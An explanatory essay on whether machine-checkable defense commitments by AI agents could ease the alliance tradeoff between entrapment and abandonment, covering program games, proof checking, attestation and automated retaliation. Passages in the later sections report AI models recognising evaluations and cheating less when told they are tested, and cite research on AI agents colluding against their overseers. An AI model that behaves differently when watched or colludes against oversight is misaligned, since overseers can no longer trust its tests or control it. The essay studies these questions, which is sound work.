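# Can machine-verifiable defense commitments end the tradeoff between entrapment and abandonment?

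## The alliance dilemma and why guarantors stay vague

A defense commitment is a guarantor's promise to fight for a protégé if an adversary attacks it. The guarantor hopes the promise will deter the attack. Governments have made such promises for centuries, mostly in treaties, and specialists call the aim extended deterrence because the threat is meant to protect someone other than the party making it. AI agents acting for governments, companies or people may eventually make similar promises. These could be machine-verifiable, meaning that another party's software could confirm both what an agent has promised and that it will do it.

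That property matters because guarantors have long faced a dilemma. A promise that looks weak invites an attack on the protégé, but one that looks strong may draw the guarantor into a war that the protégé brought on.

### Abandonment, entrapment and moral hazard

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) gave the problem its standard form in terms of abandonment and entrapment, two words that Glenn Snyder credited to Michael Mandelbaum. Abandonment is the guarantor's failure to help when someone attacks the protégé. Entrapment occurs when the guarantor ends up in a war over an interest of the protégé's that it shares only in part, or not at all. *High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin, 2026) points out that abandonment in Snyder's sense can also happen in peacetime, but defense commitments exist to rule out desertion under attack.

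Reducing the risk of entrapment tends to raise the risk of abandonment, and vice versa. A guarantor that fully backs its ally gives the ally a reason to take more risks, while one that keeps its distance gives the ally a reason to look for another protector. Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, treat this tradeoff as the core of the dilemma, which Snyder set out at greater length in his 1997 book *Alliance Politics*. They add that the weaker ally usually worries more about abandonment because it depends on the help, while the stronger one usually worries more about entrapment because it has less at stake in its ally's quarrels.

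A strong promise can lead to entrapment through moral hazard, a term from insurance. Just as a fully insured driver has less reason to look after the car, a protégé with a firm guarantee has less reason to avoid a fight or pay for its own defenses, because the guarantor will bear part of the burden. In *Constructing International Security*, Benson treats this problem as central to how governments draft alliances, since the pledge that best deters the adversary may also tempt the protégé to provoke that adversary in the hope of winning concessions. Snyder and Paul Diesing had named this tension the "deterrence-versus-restraint" dilemma in 1977.

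A protégé can also entrap its guarantor on purpose. Onea (2024), in *How to entrap your protector*, distinguishes two kinds of risk-taking protégé. One takes risks because it assumes its protector will rescue it. The other knows its protector is unwilling to intervene, and deliberately puts itself in danger of defeat to draw the protector in. Onea thinks this second strategy works best in informal arrangements, which don't specify where the protector's obligation ends. If that is right, it counts against vagueness, at least as a defense against deliberate entrapment.

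Scholars dispute how often entrapment happens. Many of those Onea responds to find hardly any clear cases, and RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have identified no war in which the United States fought for an ally that its own commitment had emboldened. But RAND also notes that Washington tried to limit the danger by attaching conditions to its alliances with the states that worried it. Counting wars therefore can't easily show whether the danger is small or whether guarantors who fear it have avoided it by attaching conditions, hedging their wording and withholding promises.

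Emboldening a protégé may even help prevent war. In *Inducing Deterrence Through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay describe an alliance in which the prospect of support makes the protégé more willing to resist, and the adversary, anticipating this, doesn't start a war. On their account, the allies want a certain amount of this moral hazard. But in their model a crisis arises by chance and the adversary then decides whether to escalate it, so the model doesn't cover a protégé that provokes the crisis itself.

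### Britain in July 1914

The best-known vague guarantor is Britain on the eve of the First World War. It had loose understandings with France (1904) and Russia (1907), but these did not oblige it to fight their adversary, Germany. In April 1912 the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, said that Britain could not bind itself to go to war beside France in all circumstances, but would "certainly not" bind itself "to Germany not to assist France."

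Grey stayed vague when a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia grew into a European crisis. *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2006) recounts that on 30 July 1914 he turned down a German offer to annex no part of France or Belgium in return for British neutrality. He gave France and Russia no firm pledge either, although the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, pressed him for one. The British cabinet was deeply split, and public opinion favored neutrality until German troops marched into Belgium. Britain then demanded that Germany withdraw, and went to war when it did not.

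Sazonov later wrote that a timely and unambiguous statement from Grey might have prevented the war. Snyder similarly thought that early support for France and Russia, together with a plain warning to Germany, might have averted it. Historians disagree, and Snyder cites Luigi Albertini, who believed Grey could have stopped the war, and A. J. P. Taylor, who believed he could not. Grey did eventually warn Germany clearly, but too late to affect its decisions. Snyder takes this as a sign that the domestic constraints on Grey were real but not absolute.

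Zagare and Kilgour use a game to defend Grey. The adversary decides whether to make a demand of the protégé, which then gives way or stands firm. If the protégé stands firm, the guarantor chooses whether to support it. If the guarantor does, the adversary backs down or fights. If not, the protégé accepts the loss and either stays with the guarantor or breaks with it. In their example, the guarantor values standing aside and keeping the protégé at 2, war at 1, and standing aside and losing the protégé at 0. If the adversary is certain to fight, standing aside is worth 2 times the chance that the protégé stays, so war is at least as good only if the chance of losing the protégé is at least one half.

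If the protégé's probability of leaving is at or above that threshold of one half, everyone can see that the guarantor will fight, so the adversary makes no demand. Below the threshold, an ironclad promise is not believable, and the guarantor does best to support the protégé with a probability below one. Zagare and Kilgour call this a straddle, and they think it was the right policy for Britain because its cabinet and public would not yet have backed a firm pledge. But a straddle never deters an adversary that prefers war to backing down, and they think Germany was such an adversary in 1914.

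Grey therefore had two reasons for staying vague. He wanted to restrain France and Russia, and he could not make a firm promise because his colleagues might not have honored it. A device that let Britain bind itself would have made a British promise credible, but Grey would still have wanted to restrain France and Russia.

### What treaties contain

Most written alliances are less vague than Grey was. Benson counted 259 alliances between 1816 and 2000 that were meant to deter threats to a member. In 74, the signatories promised to defend one another no matter what. In 139, they had to fight only if someone outside the alliance started the conflict. The other 46 were ambiguous, in that no signatory was automatically obliged to intervene.

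*Unpacking Alliances* (Benson 2011) uses treaty texts to classify alliances by their aim (to stop an adversary from doing something, or to force it to act) and by what event, if any, activates the duty to help. The 1948 Soviet treaty with Romania is an unconditional deterrent pledge, since it did not tie help to any specific action. The 1954 American treaty with Taiwan is ambiguous because it said each side would act "in accordance with its constitutional processes," which left the final decision to bodies such as Congress.

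Fewer than one in five of these alliances were vague in the strict sense. Conditions were much more common, and counting both groups, 185 of the 259 treaties, about 71 percent, let the guarantor stay out of its ally's war in some circumstances. Conditions can also be open to interpretation. Under the Triple Alliance of 1882, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy owed each other help only against an unprovoked attack, but each could judge for itself whether a partner had provoked the attack, which gave it a respectable reason to stay out of a war it didn't want to join.

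Benson also found that alliances that applied only if the adversary attacked were associated with an 18 percent lower chance that an outsider would start a conflict with a member. The other deterrent types, including ambiguous ones, showed no deterrent effect on violent conflict. These are correlations, and governments choose which kind of treaty to sign with whom. A guarantor may write an ambiguous treaty because the ally already seems likely to end up in a conflict, in which case a poor record is weak evidence about the effect of the wording.

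### When no single probability works

A small calculation shows why a guarantor might want to keep others uncertain about whether it will fight, and when that uncertainty cannot help it. The payoffs are invented to make the arithmetic easy. Let q, the intervention probability, be the chance, as the others see it, that the guarantor will fight. Peace is worth zero to everyone.

The adversary is considering an unprovoked attack. It gains 40 if the guarantor stays out and loses 60 if the guarantor fights, so its expected gain is

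40(1 − q) − 60q = 40 − 100q.

This is zero or less when q is at least 0.4. Below that, attacking pays.

The protégé, meanwhile, is considering a provocation that would lead to war. It gains 20 if the guarantor helps and loses 30 if it has to fight alone. Its expected gain is

20q − 30(1 − q) = 50q − 30,

which is zero or less when q is at most 0.6. Any q from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore keeps both of them quiet (taking it that a party with nothing to gain stays put). A firm promise, with q equal to 1, would deter the adversary and hand the protégé an expected gain of 20 from starting a war. The guarantor does better by leaving everyone in some doubt.

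If the protégé's gain from a successful provocation rises from 20 to 70, its expected gain becomes 70q − 30(1 − q), or 100q − 30, and restraint requires a q of at most 0.3. Deterrence still requires a q of at least 0.4, so no value of q satisfies both conditions.

| q | Adversary's gain from attacking | Protégé's gain from provoking, prize of 20 | Protégé's gain from provoking, prize of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
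| 0.3 | 10 | −15 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 5 | −12.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| 0.6 | −20 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | −60 | 20 | 70 |

The row for 0.35 shows a compromise that fails for a guarantor facing the larger prize, because the adversary gains by attacking and the protégé gains by provoking.

If the adversary gains *a* from an attack that nobody resists on the protégé's behalf and loses *b* if the guarantor fights, deterrence needs q to be at least *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the protégé gains *g* from a provocation with help and loses *l* without it, restraint needs q to be at most *l*/(*g* + *l*). Some q meets both requirements exactly when *ag* is no larger than *bl*. Here *bl* is 60 × 30 = 1,800 and *a* is 40, so no q meets both once *g* exceeds 45. More skillful ambiguity can't help beyond that point, because it can only raise or lower q.

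The calculation assumes that q is the same for both audiences and for both kinds of war. Diplomats have tried to give each audience a different q by telling the adversary that help is certain and the protégé that it is doubtful. Snyder saw that diplomatic channels leak, and Benson doubts that the approach could last, since each listener understands why the guarantor would want to tell the other something different. Varying q by the kind of war looks more promising. A guarantor could make q high when the attack is unprovoked and low when the protégé started the conflict, as the 139 conditional treaties are meant to do. For that to work, the adversary and the protégé must both believe that the guarantor will judge the facts as it said it would and then act on the judgment, even when it would rather not.

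A checkable promise might replace the single q with something better. The main reason to expect this comes from work on program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. Game theorists have shown that such players can sustain bargains that would collapse if each had only the other's word. Some students of alliances give reasons for doubt. Benson, writing about governments rather than software, argues that a guaranteed pledge can embolden a protégé where an uncertain one would have restrained both sides.

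## What it takes to make a promise that a machine can check

Moshe Tennenholtz gave program games their standard form in 2004. Each player submits a program that takes the text of the other players' programs as input and outputs an action in an ordinary game. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by switching programs while the others keep theirs. In 2010 Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet developed a similar theory of commitment devices, mainly with human institutions and their contracts in mind. So the idea doesn't depend on software, though software is easier to inspect than a government's intentions.

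A mutual defense pact shows why reading matters. Suppose two allies must each decide whether to defend the other. An ally gains 3 if it is defended and loses 1 if it defends the other. If both defend, each gets 2, and if both desert, each gets 0. If only one defends, it gets −1 and the deserter gets 3. Each ally does better by 1 by deserting, whatever the other does, so allies who have only each other's word both desert. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by letting the other down, although both would be better off if neither did.

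### Programs that defend each other

The simplest program that escapes this trap is CliqueBot, which compares texts:

```
CliqueBot(other):
    if other is identical to CliqueBot, character for character:
        defend
    else:
        desert
```

Two copies of CliqueBot defend each other. An ally that swapped its copy for any other program would be deserted and get at most 0 instead of 2, so neither has a reason to swap. The pact needs no court or reputation, but it is very brittle. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if someone writes a slightly different CliqueBot, the two versions will desert each other even though they mean the same thing.

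DupocBot looks at behavior instead of wording. Its name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which in a defense pact comes to "defend if I can prove that you will defend me":

```
DupocBot(other):
    search all proofs of up to k characters
    if one of them proves "other will defend DupocBot":
        defend
    else:
        desert
```

DupocBot defends only after proving that the other side will too, so nobody can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements. The outcome is less obvious when two DupocBots meet, because each will defend only if it can prove that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. Around 95 percent guessed that neither program would find a proof before its search ran out, so both would desert.

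In fact both defend, as long as k is large enough. The reason is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, adapted to proofs of limited length. Applied to the pact, the argument goes like this:

1. Write a sentence, call it S, which reads: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs will defend." Logic allows sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose S has a proof. The programs can check that proof, and S combined with the fact that it has one gives a proof that both will defend.
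3. The code makes each program defend when it finds such a proof. So if S has a proof, both defend. That is exactly what S states, which means that the reasoning so far has proved S.
4. S therefore has a proof, and by S itself both programs defend.

The circularity is harmless because one finite proof covers both programs at once, so neither needs an endless chain of proofs about what the other proves.

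CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defends its ally unless it can prove that the ally will desert. It seems friendlier than DupocBot, but by the same theorem, with the actions reversed, two CupodBots desert each other. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions that are about to become transparent to each other to adopt a DupocBot kind of policy first, because mutual trust that rests on not knowing much may collapse once each side can see how the other decides. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled what happens when the two kinds meet: the CupodBot defends the DupocBot, and the DupocBot deserts it.

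Searching through every possible proof would take far too long, since the time grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues note that the order of the search doesn't matter, so a program that tries the right proof first finishes almost at once. Allies could therefore send the proof with the program, so the recipient would only have to check it.

A program can also simulate its partner's program. Two programs that simulate each other would go on forever, so Caspar Oesterheld designed one that defends without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its partner and copies the result. With ε at 0.05, the chain of simulations ends after about 19 steps on average. This method works on programs that nobody can prove anything about, but it fails with three members, because each simulation then starts nearly two more. Cooper and colleagues fix this by having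 all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when each one stops. They also show that without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every bargain that program games allow in principle.

### The folk theorem and the bargains it permits

Tennenholtz identified those bargains by proving a folk theorem, the name game theorists give to results showing that almost any reasonable outcome can be an equilibrium. A set of average payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it with some choice of (possibly random) actions and each player gets at least its minimax payoff, which is the least that the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can.

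In the defense pact the minimax payoff is 0, since an ally that everyone deserts can still stay home. Mutual defense gives each ally 2, which is more than the minimax payoff, and mutual desertion gives each exactly 0, so both are equilibria. Some unfair bargains are equilibria too. Suppose a junior ally always defends the senior one, which returns the favor only 40 percent of the time. The senior ally gets 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 on average and the junior 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2. If each has submitted a program that deserts a partner who departs from these terms, the junior ally's best alternative is 0, so it accepts them.

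Duclaux and colleagues found a similar spread when they worked out every equilibrium among eight simple programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot, in a game with the payoffs of this pact. In one group of equilibria, both sides always cooperate and get 2 each. In another, they cooperate 11 times in 18 and average 1.5. In the last, neither side cooperates and both get 0. Letting the programs read each other added good outcomes but didn't remove the bad one. The players can't tell from the theory alone which outcome they will reach, because that depends on bargaining and on who commits first.

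Cooperation between the programs may also be bad for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues study it because they worry that AI agents will collude against the people overseeing them. An alliance that outsiders see as a conspiracy would use the same mathematics.

### What a verifier has to establish

The theorems assume that each player sees the program that will actually act for the other. In practice, a verifier needs to know what the program will do, that it is the one running, that nobody can override or replace it, and that the promised forces or money exist. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that much of this assurance has to come from systems outside the agents, such as certificates that others can check and revoke, and devices that enforce commitments.

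Proof checking is the best way to establish what a program will do. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics and software, a small core called the kernel checks every step of a proof, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. Duclaux and colleagues used Lean to check their results about DupocBot and its relatives. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over two months. The labor of writing such proofs would have been a serious objection to machine-checkable promises a few years ago, but it is a much weaker one now.

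Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding how an arbitrary program will behave, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an obstacle to program equilibrium. But a guarantor that wants to be believed can write a program that is easy to prove things about. DupocBot gives partners a reason to do so, because it deserts those whose code it can't analyze. A harder problem is that the kernel checks only the formal statement, so people still have to make sure that the statement means what the allies think they agreed to. Even in DupocBot's simple setting, readers must judge ten definitions for themselves.

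The wording of a promise can also make it harder to verify. Suppose a guarantor promises, "I will defend you unless I can prove that you started the war." A program that carries out this promise searches for such a proof and helps if it finds none. To show that a program of this kind will help, a verifier must prove that the search will fail, and Duclaux and colleagues show that this proof can be longer than any the search considers. How much longer is an open question in logic. The protégé may therefore need far more computing power to verify the promise than the guarantor needs to carry it out.

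Hardware attestation is the leading method for establishing which program is running. A chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip. The ally compares this fingerprint with that of the program it has examined. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell hardware that can do this. But in October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server taps its memory with less than $1,000 of equipment, extracts signing keys and forges attestations. Chipmakers generally regard physical attacks as outside what these features protect against. That should trouble an ally more than it would a company renting a cloud server, because the guarantor keeps the machine in its own building and has a motive to forge the signature.

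The fingerprint must also cover more than the model. Chan and colleagues distinguish a model from an agent instance, which is the model together with a particular user, memory and set of tools. Two instances of the same model can behave differently, so confirming that a server runs the right model doesn't show what the agent will do.

Smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, offer some protection against replacement. Many independent computers maintain the blockchain's ledger together, so no single owner can secretly change the code. But a large enough majority can overrule any smart contract. In 2016, after an attacker stole money from a large fund called the DAO, most users of the Ethereum blockchain adopted a version of the ledger that returned it. Many contracts also include a way to upgrade their code, which thieves can try to exploit. In February 2025, thieves took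 about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after its staff approved a transaction that looked like a routine transfer but replaced the code that controlled the wallet.

A smart contract can pay out money that it holds, but it can't order a division to move. For armed force, the nearest equivalent is an automatic weapon system. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of Soviet nuclear controls that sensors alone could presumably set off. The Soviet government told outsiders little about them, which weakened their value as a deterrent. The post also warns that even if a device is simple and transparent, its owner may have arranged the surroundings beforehand so that it will fail.

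A program could run exactly as promised and still send its order to a brigade that doesn't exist, so a checkable promise also requires proof of the means to act. Anyone can see how much money a smart contract holds, but checking military forces requires inspectors. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear bases. The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty's term ended in February 2026. Inspection is a mature technique, but it depends on the continued consent of the inspected party, which tends to withdraw it when relations are bad. That is also when allies and adversaries most want the information.

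None of these checks has to be perfect for deterrence to work. Suppose the guarantor will stay out if any one of the four conditions fails, and that the failures are independent. A verifier that is 95 percent sure of each condition should put the intervention probability q at 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. At 80 percent each, q is about 0.41. The adversary in the earlier calculation held back once q reached 0.4, so even the weaker checks would barely deter it. But the guarantor would then have built an elaborate verification system to produce the kind of middling probability that Grey produced by being vague. Independence is also a generous assumption, because a guarantor that meant to cheat would target the weakest check.

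### Why a trained network is harder to check than short code

DupocBot has only a few lines, and a mathematician can work out what it will do against whole classes of opponents. The AI agents that might one day make defense promises are mostly neural networks, whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Lin and colleagues describe these as opaque to other agents. The weights have no readable structure, and quite different sets can produce the same behavior. An ally given all the weights would have full transparency in the formal sense but might learn very little from them.

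That leaves testing, in which an ally puts the network through many imagined crises and watches what it does. Duclaux and colleagues explain that if the ally sees only how a program behaves on a set of test cases, the program's owner can change what it does in every other case without the ally noticing. Tests can rule out such cheating only if the program can't tell a real crisis from a test.

Current models often consider that they might be in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended.

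This number is a problem for the test results only if the model can tell a test from a real war and acts on the difference. A model that suspected a test every time, including in a real war, might behave the same way in both, and its test results would then be a good guide. There is some evidence that models act on suspicion of a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43 percent of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, signs of test awareness inside the model were connected to a concrete choice it made. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how those choices changed.

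A small experiment suggests that a model's behavior can change substantially when it is told it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a few days and used one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. Still, a guarantor whose model behaved like this could do well in every announced inspection and act differently in a war.

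One way around the problem is for the network to negotiate and then write a short program that makes the actual decision. The ally then examines the program instead of the network. In a similar system by Lin and colleagues, language models write strategies as source code and read other players' code. Their reading is only an approximate interpretation, but allies could use a proof checker on the same short program to get a guarantee. The difficulty returns if the program has to rely on a network to determine whether an attack has happened and who began it, which is a problem of checking facts about the world.

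If the parties have to keep the network, they might jointly build a much more capable system to judge whether each of them means what it promises. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* doubts that this would be cheap, because the arbitrator would need to remain much more capable than everyone it judges, and the gains from trustworthy promises might not cover the cost. A reader's comment on the post suggests that examining one network might be enough if its owner first committed, perhaps through a blockchain, to using only that network. This would address the risk that the owner later substitutes another network, but it would not help an ally whose tests the network can recognize.

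### When the check is only partial

In practice an ally will usually have only partial knowledge of the guarantor's program. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability for every program its opponent might have submitted. Their main theorem is about undetectable deviations, which a player has if it can always switch to a program that takes whichever action the player prefers but looks the same to the opponent. If both players have them, pure strategies (those that don't randomize over programs) can sustain only the outcomes that were already sustainable in the original game. In the defense pact, both allies then desert, however much irrelevant detail each has learned about the other's code.

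They then tested cases between full and zero knowledge, using their eight programs and the payoffs of the pact. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removes. Each program also had a level of caution, which is the minimum probability of facing a kind of opponent it would cooperate with that it requires before cooperating. At a caution of 0.8, with information about how the programs behave, every equilibrium led to mutual desertion at a transparency of 0.47, but an equilibrium of full cooperation appeared at 0.48. The researchers also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common, and every population above the threshold reached full cooperation.

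Less cautious programs needed much less transparency to cooperate. At a caution of 0.5, full cooperation became possible at a transparency of 0.14 when the information was about behavior, and at 0.07 when it was about the text of the code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency. So allies willing to act on good odds can cooperate with rather poor inspection, but they risk being exploited, because a DupocBot that acts on probabilities is no longer safe from exploitation.

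The exact thresholds shouldn't be applied to real alliances, because they depend on which eight programs are in the pool and on an assumption about the open question of proof length. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but without a single clean threshold. The abruptness seems more likely to carry over, so better inspection may achieve nothing for a long time and then a great deal at once.

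A more discouraging result comes from the economist Kyle Bagwell, who showed in 1995 that even slight noise in observing a commitment can destroy its value. Suppose a guarantor can bind itself to fight by spending 1 on the device and the forces on standby. If the protégé is attacked, a bound guarantor has to fight and loses a further 50, while a free one stays out and loses 20. The adversary again gains 40 from an unopposed attack and loses 60 if the guarantor fights. If the adversary can see perfectly whether the guarantor is bound, the guarantor binds itself, because that prevents the attack and it loses only the 1 it spent, rather than the 20 it would lose by staying free.

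Now suppose the adversary's inspection gives the wrong answer 1 percent of the time. If everyone is certain that the guarantor will bind itself, the adversary will treat a report that the guarantor is free as an error and hold back anyway. But then the guarantor can skip the binding, save 1 and still be safe, so the expectation that it binds can't hold. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, the guarantor stays free and the adversary attacks, just as they would without an inspection.

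Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that this result depends on ruling out randomization. They showed that such games also have a mixed-strategy equilibrium whose outcome approaches that of perfect observation as the noise shrinks. In the example, the guarantor binds itself about 98.5 percent of the time. The adversary never attacks after a report that the guarantor is bound, and attacks about 5 percent of the time after a report that it is free. That small risk of attack makes binding worthwhile for the guarantor, while the adversary takes a report that the guarantor is free seriously because it is occasionally true. The guarantor's average loss is about 1.03, compared with 1 under perfect inspection, and an attack happens in roughly one of every 800 cases.

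The equilibrium in which the guarantor never binds still exists alongside this one. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory in which players choose the good equilibrium, but players who expect the worst could still end up in the other. Bagwell's argument also holds only if binding is a burden to the guarantor. If the guarantor gains nothing by secretly staying free, it has no reason to cheat, even if the adversary ignores bad reports, and the commitment survives the noise. Making a checkable promise less burdensome to keep in force may therefore be worth as much to the guarantor as making the inspection more accurate.

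## Whether binding promises remove the fear of abandonment

A guarantor can sign a defense treaty sincerely and still prefer to stay out of the war when its protégé is attacked. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best plan to announce in advance is no longer the best plan to carry out later. It gives the protégé a reason to fear abandonment even by a guarantor it trusts, and it is the main reason to want promises that execute automatically.

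### Why sincerity isn't enough

The guarantor in the inspection example loses 50 if it fights for the protégé and 20 if it stays out. Before any attack, it wants everyone to believe it will fight, because then the adversary holds back. After an attack, deterrence has failed, and fighting would add 30 to the guarantor's losses. The adversary can work this out in advance, so it puts the intervention probability q at 0, attacks and gains 40.

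No one in this example has lied. The loss of 20 includes the damage that desertion does to the guarantor's reputation, so a guarantor with many other allies might face a larger loss and keep its word. But the adversary and the protégé have to guess the size of that loss, and the guarantor has an incentive to exaggerate it.

The attack can also change what a state stands to lose by staying out. Adam Kuź, a political scientist writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls this the Corcyra dilemma, after a Greek city-state that asked Athens for help against Corinth in 433 BCE. Athens agreed only to a defensive alliance and at first sent ten ships with restrictive orders. When fighting broke out at Sybota, Athens found it hard to keep to those limits. Kuź thinks the United States could face the same problem over Taiwan, which it has not promised to defend. Once China attacked, staying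 out would risk Taiwan itself and America's standing with Japan and the Philippines.

Suppose that in the example, the guarantor's loss if it stays out rises from 20 to 60 once the attack happens. The guarantor now fights and loses 50. The adversary attacked because it expected no resistance, and it loses 60. Both would have preferred the peace that the guarantor could have secured by spending 1 on a binding device. Even so, Kuź opposes an unconditional American guarantee to Taiwan, partly because it would make entrapment more likely.

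### What automatic execution removes and what it leaves

If the guarantor's forces or money move automatically when the attack comes, it no longer matters that the guarantor would by then prefer to stay out. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal." Leaders can also tie their hands by making public threats, putting weapons on hair-trigger alert or letting junior officers decide when to launch. These methods all raise the risk of war, but a person still has to choose to fire. In the example, full automation raises q from 0 to 1, which deters the adversary.

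An override that lets the guarantor cancel the order after the attack would undo this. The guarantor still prefers losing 20 to losing 50, so it will cancel, and q goes back to 0. A slow override does less harm. If canceling is so slow that the guarantor succeeds in only half of cases, q is 0.5, which is still above the 0.4 that deters this adversary.

Chance breakdowns and equipment shortages, like imperfect checks, only lower q somewhat. Sabotage is more serious, because an adversary that can hack the device can make it fail on the day it attacks. A long record of reliable tests would then be weak evidence that the device will work when the protégé needs it.

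The guarantor might also repeal the promise before an attack. If repeal required a year's notice, the guarantor would still be bound even if it saw an attack coming within a month. The adversary could wait out the year, so the protégé would still have to fear abandonment, but it would have that year to arm itself or find another protector.

Even a perfect device makes entrapment worse if the promise is unconditional. The protégé then gains by provoking a war, as in the first example, and the guarantor loses 50. Without a promise, the guarantor would lose only 20, when the adversary attacks. Suppose the guarantor thinks the protégé will get a chance to provoke a war with probability p. If it binds itself, it loses 1 + 50p on average, so it should do so only if p is below 0.38. An unconditional device might therefore suit a protégé with few quarrels, but the guarantor would want to add conditions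 for a more adventurous one.

The best-known attempt to automate a military response is Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a Soviet system built during the Cold War that may still be active in some form. It was less automatic than its reputation suggests. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working link to the leadership, it gave launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

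Perimeter was a response to the fear that a first strike would kill the Soviet leaders before they could retaliate. It therefore addressed a possible inability to retaliate, whereas a protégé usually doubts its guarantor's willingness to defend it. Nuclear guarantors are also unlikely to build something similar for their allies. The United States, Britain, France and China have all made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia hasn't.

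### Whether people believe an automatic threat

Automation can deter only if the other side believes in it. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with three survey experiments in Britain. All three are set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

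In one version, Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other, Russian AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Respondents in the first study were told that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this wording from the other two studies because they worried it might exaggerate the effect, since a real system could well have an override. They asked respondents how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line, and whether they would support crossing it.

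| Study | Respondents | Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | Effect on support for crossing the red line | Effect on the perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, September 2023 | 800 UK citizens | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| 2, February 2024 | About 1,060 UK citizens | Higher | No significant effect | Higher |
| 3, October 2024 | 117 members of Parliament | None (about 39 percent in both versions) | About 9 points lower | No significant effect |

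In the first study, 20 percent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read about the ordinary one. But between 42 and 47 percent supported crossing it in both groups. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this partly to Britain's treaty obligation to Estonia and partly to a suspicion that Russia was bluffing. They had expected automation to make people more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons, but found no significant effect on any of these.

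The results for members of Parliament are the most puzzling. Because the sample was small, each member read both versions, in random order. Automation made them less willing to cross the red line, yet they thought nuclear use equally likely with or without it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it. Members may also have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. Binding is supposed to deter by raising q, but neither explanation depends on a higher q.

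All three studies also assumed verification, which is the hardest part. To compare strong forms of both threats, Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. The experiments therefore measure how people judge a verified automatic threat, but they provide no evidence that anyone could verify one. Even with this assurance, members of Parliament put the chance of nuclear use at only about 39 percent, far below the q of 1 that binding achieves in theory.

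A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), calls the effects "meaningful but modest" and says that verification would be extremely difficult. A government is unlikely to share the source code of such a system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation helps a government get its way, the government also has a reason to falsely claim to have automated. A guarantor might be willing to show its code to the protégé, but it also needs the adversary to believe in the device.

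A modest effect can still matter if it raises q past the threshold for deterrence. The adversary in the earlier example attacks when q is 0.3 but not when it is 0.42, so a rise of 0.12 would be enough to stop it. If q started at 0.1, the same rise would bring it only to 0.22, and the adversary would still attack.

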